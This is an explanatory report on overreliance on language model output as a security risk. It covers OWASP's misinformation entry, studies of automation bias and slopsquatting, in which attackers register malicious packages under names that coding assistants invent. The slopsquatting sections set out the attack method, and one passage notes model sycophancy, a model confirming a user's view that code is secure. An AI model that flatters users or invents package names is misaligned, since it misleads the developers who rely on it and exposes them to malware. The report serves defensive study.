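# Overreliance on language model outputs as a security risk, and how layered measures reduce it

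## What is overreliance on a language model, and why is it listed as a security risk?

Overreliance on a language model (a program that writes text or code on request) means acting on the model's output when it is wrong, or giving the model a task it should not have. For example, a coding assistant might recommend a software package (ready-made code for download) under a name it made up. If an attacker has already seen assistants produce that name and has registered it on a public repository with malicious code, a developer who follows the recommendation installs that code on the company's machines.

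The case follows an example scenario in OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, one entry in a list of the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. In its scenario, the model's output is false and a person acts on it without checking. The field mostly uses separate terms for these two failures, although OWASP has moved from one to the other over three editions of the list.

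### Wrong outputs and wrong decisions

A hallucination is fabricated or false output that reads as fact. OWASP attributes hallucinations to models filling gaps in their training data with statistical patterns. A made-up package name is a hallucination whether or not anyone installs the package. Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement. Someone with this tendency can still check the system's output on a given occasion.

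Overreliance happens when nobody checks a language model's output, or when the check fails. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, so a programmer who accepts a suggestion with a security flaw has overrelied, whatever that programmer felt about the tool. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have helped. Appropriate reliance means using the output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong.

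The table below applies these terms to a developer who receives 1,000 suggestions from a coding assistant. The counts are invented.

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 855 (appropriate reliance) | 45 (underreliance) | 900 |
| Output wrong | 60 (overreliance) | 40 (appropriate reliance) | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

This developer accepts 60 of the 100 wrong suggestions, an overreliance rate of 60%, and rejects 45 of the 900 right ones, an underreliance rate of 5%. That makes 895 good decisions out of 1,000. A colleague who accepted everything unread would make 900 good decisions, but would let all 100 errors into the software instead of 60. Overall accuracy can therefore hide the failure that matters for security, which is a good reason to report overreliance and underreliance separately. Ibrahim and colleagues found that some researchers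 do this, while others add the two together or take their ratio.

A better model can reduce the number of accepted errors even as overreliance rises. If 990 of the 1,000 suggestions were right and the developer stopped checking altogether, the overreliance rate would rise to 100%, but accepted errors would fall from 60 to 10. For most purposes that is an improvement. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more necessary as models improve, because the remaining errors are more convincing and harder to detect. In security, even ten errors could be serious, since an attacker may need only one.

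Real use seldom fits neatly into four categories. An answer can be mostly right but wrong in one part, and a user may keep some parts and drop others. Accepting a suggestion also doesn't prove reliance on it, because the user may have intended to do the same thing anyway. Some experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before and after the advice and count how often they switch. Others measure how far people move towards the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Neither method detects mistaken delegation, where the user should not have given the model the task at all.

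For open-ended tasks with no answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues propose checking whether the person who relied on the model got the result they wanted. They add that the follow-up must be long enough for the consequences to appear. In security that could take a long time, because a flawed login page works normally until somebody attacks it.

Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to behave well, whereas reliance is an action. The two often go together, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A developer who distrusts the assistant may still install a package it suggests because a release is due. Survey responses expressing scepticism about AI are therefore weak evidence that staff check its output. OWASP blurs the distinction by describing overreliance as "excessive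 trust" combined with a failure to verify, of which an organisation can observe only the second.

### When an error becomes a security problem

Much overreliance has little to do with security. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that a model had made up. Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers wrong information, and the airline lost the resulting lawsuit. Both mistakes were costly, but neither made a computer system easier to break into.

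Attackers can exploit a model's errors when those errors are predictable. In OWASP's scenario, attackers experiment with popular assistants to find package names that the assistants repeatedly make up, then publish malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. If assistants made up a different name every time, attackers wouldn't know which names to register. An attacker can also cause the error. In an example from OWASP's *LLM09*, the 2023 version of the entry, a news organisation relies heavily on a model to write its articles, and someone feeds the model misleading information so that the organisation spreads it.

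Other errors weaken a system with no attacker involved at the time. In an example from the 2023 entry, a development team accepts code with insecure default settings, and the weakness stays in the product for anyone to find. Wrong output can also misdirect defenders. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, which sells application security tools, describes a hypothetical engineer who spends three hours investigating a critical vulnerability that an assistant reported but that does not exist.

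Whether some cases of overreliance are security risks is debatable. In one OWASP scenario, a company offers an insufficiently accurate chatbot for medical diagnosis, patients come to harm, and the company loses in court. A security engineer could reasonably call that a product safety failure. OWASP includes it because its entry covers reputational damage and legal liability as well as security breaches, so any count of incidents under this heading may include some that involved no breach.

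### The difference from improper output handling

The same list contains a related risk, improper output handling, in which an application passes a model's text to another system without validating or cleaning it. For example, if a chatbot's reply contains a script and a web page displays the reply unchanged, the visitor's browser may run the script even if nobody believes the reply. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man explains that overreliance concerns people who trust that output is accurate, while improper handling concerns what software does with the output. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, OWASP's current edition draws a similar line between output that is wrong and unsafe use of output.

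A practical test is to ask whether the output would still cause harm if it were true. An accurate summary of a web page can still carry a hostile script, so the application has to encode the summary so that the browser treats it as text. The made-up package name does harm only because no genuine package of that name exists. It is an ordinary string of letters that a filter for dangerous characters would let through, so someone has to look the package up.

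Some cases involve both overreliance and improper output handling. If an application automatically runs a wrong command written by a model, the damage comes partly from the error and partly from running the command unchecked. OWASP listed insecure code under "Overreliance" in 2023, but Respan reports that the 2026 edition puts insecure code from coding assistants under improper output handling. The consequences of overreliance are therefore spread across more than one entry in the current list.

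### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

OWASP's 2023 list gave overreliance its own entry, in ninth place. OWASP defined it as people or systems trusting erroneous but authoritative-sounding output "without oversight or confirmation". In the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the ninth entry "Misinformation". It now treated the false output itself as the vulnerability, and overreliance as a related issue that makes the impact worse.

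Each heading has merits. Developers can do more about an application's outputs than about its users' habits, so "Misinformation" directs attention to the people most able to act. But the older name, "Overreliance", reflected the fact that false output does nothing until someone uses it. It also covered cases where the model performs as well as anyone could expect and the mistake was asking it at all.

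The August 2026 edition partly brings the old idea back by making believability part of the definition of misinformation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the entry covers output that is wrong, unfounded, misleading or missing something important, yet believable enough to sway a person's decision, an automated process or an agent (a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files). Invicti quotes the guide's description of how "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". OWASP also maintains a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, and Respan notes that many real incidents involve risks from both lists.

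The entry rose from ninth to seventh in the 2026 edition. Earlier rankings were based entirely on a vote among practitioners, but for 2026 the project also used records of actual incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote made up 75% of the final weight and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders deliberately kept the data's share small because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

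Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list. A hypothetical example shows how such a gap can produce only a modest move. If the project used a weighted average of the two ranks, an entry ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident data would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. This is higher on the list than the vote alone would place it, but still in the lower half.

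Invicti thinks seventh place is probably still too low because many teams judge the risk by how people used models in the past. That may be right, but incident counts have distortions of their own. Prompt injection, which is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. The project's leaders kept it first because they judged that defenders work hard enough to keep most attacks out of the public record. Publicity can presumably push other counts up, since a false citation comes to light in open court while a company may never disclose a break-in. A raw count also gives a small embarrassment the same weight as a serious breach. The incident record is good evidence that wrong output causes trouble more often than practitioners assume, but much weaker evidence of how severe the trouble is.

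### Counting overreliance itself

OWASP's figures concern wrong output. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count human failures, meaning incidents in which people relied on an AI system without adequate verification or oversight. They gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and descriptions of 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. All three models received the same instructions to identify such incidents and leave out plain technical failures, privacy violations and scams. An incident counted only if all three agreed, which gave 147 cases, or 11%. The yearly number rose as AI came into wider use.

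The count covers all kinds of AI systems, so some of the 147 incidents have nothing to do with language models, and a short description may not show whether anyone checked the output. To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes. The researcher's labels matched the models' on 78. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.53, which the paper calls moderate.

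In that check, the human reader and the models each marked 37 of the 100 incidents as overreliance, and they agreed on 26. The human therefore disagreed with 11 of the models' 37 positives and 11 of their 63 negatives. At the same error rates, about 44 of the 147 cases in the full database would drop out, but roughly 200 missed ones would be added because negatives are far more numerous there, for a total near 300. This estimate is shaky. It rests on one person's reading, and the paper describes a sample with 50 positives and 50 negatives, which does not fit the 37 it reports. Still, the estimate suggests that 147 is more likely too low than too high, even before considering unreported incidents. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe a trend but want further validation before anyone uses them to support a stronger claim. They also acknowledge a general lack of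 empirical evidence on how common overreliance on language models is, and attribute it partly to poor measurement methods.

### Four kinds of measure

The remedies in OWASP's entries fall into four kinds. Technical measures improve or check the output before anyone acts on it. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents fetched when the user asks a question. User-facing measures change the interface, for instance by clearly labelling AI-generated content. Communication measures tell users about risks and limitations, including that the application may give them false information. Education measures teach people to verify output themselves, for instance through training specific to their field.

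In its 2025 entry, OWASP added a separate item for training, which the 2023 entry lacked, and warned that the human reviewers a company appoints to catch errors also need training against overreliance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 recommendations include grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The leaders of the 2026 edition also advise developers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Several measures together might stop an error that gets past any one of them, provided they don't all miss the same errors. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 entry gives a figure for how much any of its measures reduces the risk.

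## Why do people accept wrong answers from a language model?

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of overreliance into features of the model, the system around it and the user. In practice, these causes combine. A confidently worded error does more damage when the reader is in a hurry, doesn't know the subject and has seen the same tool get its last fifty answers right.

### How the answer is worded

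A wrong answer from a language model usually has the same fluent sentences and tidy structure as a right one. In a person's writing, this polish is some evidence of knowledge, but a model produces it for every answer. Ibrahim and colleagues call this expert mimicry and argue that users mistake polish for reliability. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) links the problem to a wider psychological effect in which clear, fluent claims feel truer.

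Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a developer asks a model to confirm that a login page is secure, the model may agree, and the developer may treat that as a second opinion even though it mostly repeats their own.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. Their 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

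One of their tests measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, but the participants' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' default explanations therefore conveyed little of the available information about which answers were doubtful. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so the participants saw far more doubtful answers than most users would.

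### Confident wording and reliance on it

Overconfident wording does harm only if people act on it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combine the two in one measure:

overreliance risk = share of confidently worded answers that are wrong × rate at which people rely on confident wording

If 15 of 100 confidently worded answers are wrong and people rely on two thirds of such answers, they will rely on about 10 wrong ones.

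To estimate the share of wrong answers, the researchers put 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages to GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their prompts contained sample answers that expressed certainty or doubt, so that the models would do the same. To estimate reliance, they recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English. With each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. On average, participants relied on confident openings 65% of the time.

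| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.64% | 23.36% | 41.10% | 41.93% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

For GPT-4o in English, 11.26% of confidently worded answers were wrong, and multiplying that rate by 0.6634 gives the 7.47% in the table. The risk in Japanese was nearly 1.6 times as high. GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers, so the extra hedging protected them less.

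All three models date from 2024, so these figures are no guide to current products. The paper's text also gives lower average error rates for the Llama models than its table implies. The measure is narrower than its name suggests because it covers only confidently worded answers. These made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers, so confident errors that people relied on would come to about 3% of all its English answers. The measure is also accurate only if people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. They did in the experiment, where nobody saw the rest of the reply, but a real user might notice that the rest makes no sense. Other evidence suggests more risk, because models rarely say how certain they are unless asked, and people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

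### The cost of checking

Accepting an answer unread can be reasonable when the model rarely makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If an error is present, finding it takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes R minutes, while missing it wastes c minutes later. Checking is worth the time only if the model's error rate is above κ / (c − R). With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

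A developer may accept a wrong answer without checking it because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and fixing an error it catches takes 10. If the error is missed, the company loses 600 minutes, but the developer who accepted it loses only 60. Checking then saves the developer time only if more than 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, of answers are wrong, so skipping the check can seem sensible even if one answer in eleven is wrong. This seems especially likely with security errors, since much of the harm from a break-in falls on customers and colleagues.

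Some errors are also much harder to find than others. A lawyer can look up a made-up citation, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that finding a precedent the model left out means redoing the research. Public defenders have a similar problem with AI that scans video evidence. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), they would have to watch hours of footage to verify its work, which defeats the purpose of using it. Similarly, a security engineer can test a vulnerability that a model reports, but has to audit the code to find one that it missed.

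Accepting an answer may take one click. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 participants as they used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and measured how far these affected the participants' final work. They then grouped short stretches of the mouse and keyboard activity by similarity and looked for patterns that went with high or low overreliance.

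The researchers found five patterns of behavior. On the trip task, participants who overrelied heavily on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited, while those who overrelied less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the result. Less reliant participants also read the task closely at the start, consulted the chatbot once before working alone, and edited specific parts of the text. More reliant participants went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked. In the fifth pattern, participants paused for a long time before asking the chatbot a question, then accepted its answer. Pausing didn't prevent the error, perhaps because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to justify its wrong ranking when asked.

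These are correlations, and most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks. Participants also had to use the chatbot and finish within 15 minutes. An employer couldn't fairly identify careless staff by counting how often they paste.

### Time pressure and "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

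In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answers were accurate and 31.5% when they were faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

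The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points, which is a better estimate of the harm. The experiments also used puzzles designed to mislead, which are unlike most work. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not a complete map of how people use AI.

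In the second experiment, participants with a 30-second limit followed wrong advice about as often as those without one (72.3% and 74.6% of the time). But across the three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject the wrong answer and find the right one. They did so in 6.2% of the cases in which they consulted a faulty chatbot, about 12 percentage points below the rate without time pressure. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

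Pathologists showed a similar pattern in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested an AI aid for estimating the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made their estimates less accurate. The rate is much lower than in the puzzles, partly because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. The pathologists had also formed their own view before seeing the advice.

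Motivation seems to matter more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received immediate feedback and money for correct answers rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. So at least some of the people who accept wrong answers could catch them if they had a reason to try.

### What the user knows and expects

Automation bias is older than language models. Research in aviation found that people both overlooked problems an automated system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias, which also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Shaw and Nave also found large individual differences. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while people who scored higher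 on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

Someone who doesn't know the subject has little basis for disagreeing. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Being more sceptical would not, on its own, have helped them; it would have made their answers less accurate. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that a model writes in the same style on every subject, so a non-specialist can't tell from the style where it is weak.

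Expertise helps, but experts still accept wrong answers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) discusses an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automated checks fail in two, and had a silent error that the checks didn't detect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners caught 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable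 difference, which suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people but familiarity with the tool does not.

A run of correct answers can also make people check less. One regular AI user told the same researchers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are very small, and overall participants did no better on silent errors after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). If the effect is real, a visible failure makes people more careful for about one task.

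A run of correct answers can mislead even a careful observer. A model that gets one answer in 200 wrong has a 78% chance of answering 50 questions without an error (0.995^50). Fifty correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the next one needs no check. By Lijo's calculation, a worker would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

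Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs and becomes suspicious of 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If one output in 10 is wrong, the reviewer has 90 justified suspicions and 45 false alarms, so two suspicions in three lead to a real error. If one in 200 is wrong, the reviewer has four or five justified suspicions and about 50 false alarms, so only one suspicion in twelve leads to a real error. Checking each suspicion takes time, so a reviewer who has to check a dozen to find one error will probably start to ignore the weaker ones and miss some real errors.

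In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that participants missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, professional readers of breast scans missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, although readers found the same cancers when half of the cases did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reports the effect among airport security staff and describes it as stubborn.

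Reading code is different from searching an image, so the exact percentages may not carry over. As a rough guide, a reviewer with these miss rates would miss 16 of the 100 errors at an error rate of one in 10. At one in 200, the reviewer would miss one or two of the five errors, using the miss rate for 1% as a stand-in. Each error is nearly twice as likely to be missed at the lower rate, but far fewer are missed in total.

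### Would better models end the problem?

A better model therefore helps if the amount of work stays the same, as it helped the developer in the earlier example who stopped checking. But better models would end the problem only if the remaining errors did little harm and people didn't start using models for more work.

The number of errors that remain depends heavily on the task. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 10 of 25 answers that ChatGPT and Gemini gave to questions about a set of documents, and in 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites much lower rates for clinical summaries, with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. It argues that errors this rare go unnoticed individually but add up when an organisation produces many summaries. The tasks are too different for these figures to show a trend, and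 none of them is an error rate for current models in general.

Lijo's model shows why quality might not improve even if a language model's error rate falls. A worker who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time spends about 12 minutes on each task when the language model is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes when it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases 0.85% of tasks end with an undetected error, because the worker uses the whole improvement to save time. Fewer errors get through only once the language model's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the worker stops checking.

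Overestimating the model's accuracy makes this worse. If the worker thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 10%, they check for less than a minute and miss errors in about 8.5% of tasks. Lijo tested this idea on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it had the true error rate, but it let one through in 22.5% of briefs when Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were. This result supports the reasoning but doesn't show how people behave.

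*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) tested 181 professional recruiters, hired to review 44 résumés with AI recommendations of varying quality. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects such trials, recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. More experienced recruiters drove the effect. This is the strongest evidence here that a better tool can produce worse decisions, though it comes from one hiring task, and a much better AI might have more than made up for the lost attention.

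People may also give better models more to do. With the miss rates above, a reviewer who sees one error in every 200 outputs would let through as many errors as one who sees an error in every 10, once the volume of work had grown about elevenfold. If the first reviewer stopped reading and let through all five errors in every 1,000 outputs, growth of a little over threefold would be enough. Such growth is plausible with agents, because a single request can produce many actions. Yet many deployments still rely mainly on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

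Better models will probably reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes, as long as the work people delegate to them doesn't grow faster than error rates fall. Fewer errors are less reassuring in security, where a single one can be enough to cause a breach.

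## How does an invented package name let an attacker in?

Most programs depend on packages that strangers wrote. Developers download them from a registry, a public service that stores packages by name. The two largest are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a publisher's first upload.

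To install a Python package, a developer types "pip install" and the package's name. The installer looks up the name and downloads the package. By default, it fetches the latest version, as *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains. A package can contain a script that runs during installation with the same access to files and passwords as the developer. Malware can therefore run before the developer uses any part of the package.

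If nobody has registered the invented package name, the install command fails with an error and does no harm. But once someone registers it, the same command downloads whatever that person uploaded.

### How slopsquatting works

In OWASP's scenario, an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented. To find names worth registering, the attacker asks popular models many ordinary programming questions and looks up every package name in the answers. The attacker never has to tamper with the model or contact the developers who later install the malicious package. Uploading a package is free, so the main cost is asking the questions. Churilov estimates that the model fees for a search of five models came to about $1,160.

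Nesbitt (2025) traces the word "slopsquatting" to a conversation with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", an older attack in which someone registers a near copy of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype the original. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, npm defends against typosquatting by refusing names too similar to existing ones.

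In slopsquatting, the model invents the package name and the developer copies it correctly, so careful typing doesn't help. The name also doesn't have to look like a popular one. When researchers compared invented Python names with the closest real ones, only 13.4% differed by one or two characters, while 48.6% differed by six or more. A rule against lookalike names would therefore miss most invented names.

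### How often models invented names in 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *We Have a Package for You!*, the first systematic study of the problem, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on two sets of programming questions. One set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

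Code alone doesn't reveal which packages it needs, because a program may load a package under a different name from the one in the registry. For example, Python programs load beautifulsoup4 as bs4. The researchers therefore collected any install commands in the answers and also asked each model to list the packages, once from its code and once from the original question. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

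The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases (19.7%) the package didn't exist. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, and the open models included some very small ones, so the gap isn't due only to whether a model is open or commercial. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

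An attacker needs invented names that come up repeatedly. The researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask each question several times and keep only the stable names. Real victims would be less predictable than this test suggests, because they would word their questions differently and might use a different model. Of the invented names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models.

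### What changed by 2026

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected one response per question from each model, for a total of 199,840. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions. The first column below gives the share of package mentions that were invented, and the second gives the share of responses with at least one invented name. The last two columns break down the first column by programming language.

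| | Mentions | Responses | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, the best of which invented 3.59% of its package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, falls within the same range as the others. Every model now has a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, whereas JavaScript had the higher average in 2024. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by responses because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. About 3.1% of its usable responses contained an invented name.

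The comparison with 2024 is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and the lines of code that load packages, while Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the models directly. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low. Models released since April may do better or worse.

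Earlier versions of Churilov's paper overstated the rates of invented names, mainly because they checked names against old package lists and counted some correct code as wrong. If a program loaded a real package by its correct import name, they counted that name as invented when the registry had no package called that. They also counted strings that no registry would accept as a name, and packages that appeared after the lists were made but before the models answered. Fixing these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names of real packages.

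For the new version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registries in November. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package existed, Churilov checked its creation date and counted the name as invented only if somebody had registered it after the model's response.

Other studies show how much the measured rate depends on the choice of models, questions and counting rules. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Counting components that come with Python itself as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

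At the other extreme, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found that modern coding models almost never invented packages for realistic Python tasks, after accounting for packages whose import name differs from their install name. They call slopsquatting a tail risk, meaning a rare event at the edge of normal use. One of their six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a 5.13% rate of invented Python packages in Churilov's test, so much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Developers who ask about well-known packages face less risk than those who ask about obscure ones.

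### Names that every model invents

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once.

All five models invented these names, but each name came up only about 26 times on average, or roughly five times per model in 40,000 responses. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from the same tutorials and forum posts, which called a package by an informal name, and produced others by extending a real naming pattern too far. If so, correcting one company's model wouldn't remove the error from the others.

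Of the 104 names, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package. The difference from typosquatting is therefore less clear for the most widely shared names, although the registered package may be one that hardly anyone uses.

An attacker can't claim every name. Socket, a software security company, judged that outsiders could register 12 of the current 16 npm names. The other four belong to a section of npm that an existing organisation controls. PyPI's security team found that its rules left 41 names on an earlier, longer list open to registration, but did not say which ones.

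### Do people register the invented names?

Churilov meant to keep the list of shared names private but published it by accident on 30 April 2026 and did not remove it until 7 November. This created a natural experiment. If publicity attracts attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than the others.

In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), including 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main test compared published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and how often the models used them. People registered 0 of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones in this comparison. The difference was −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5, so Churilov found no detectable effect of publication.

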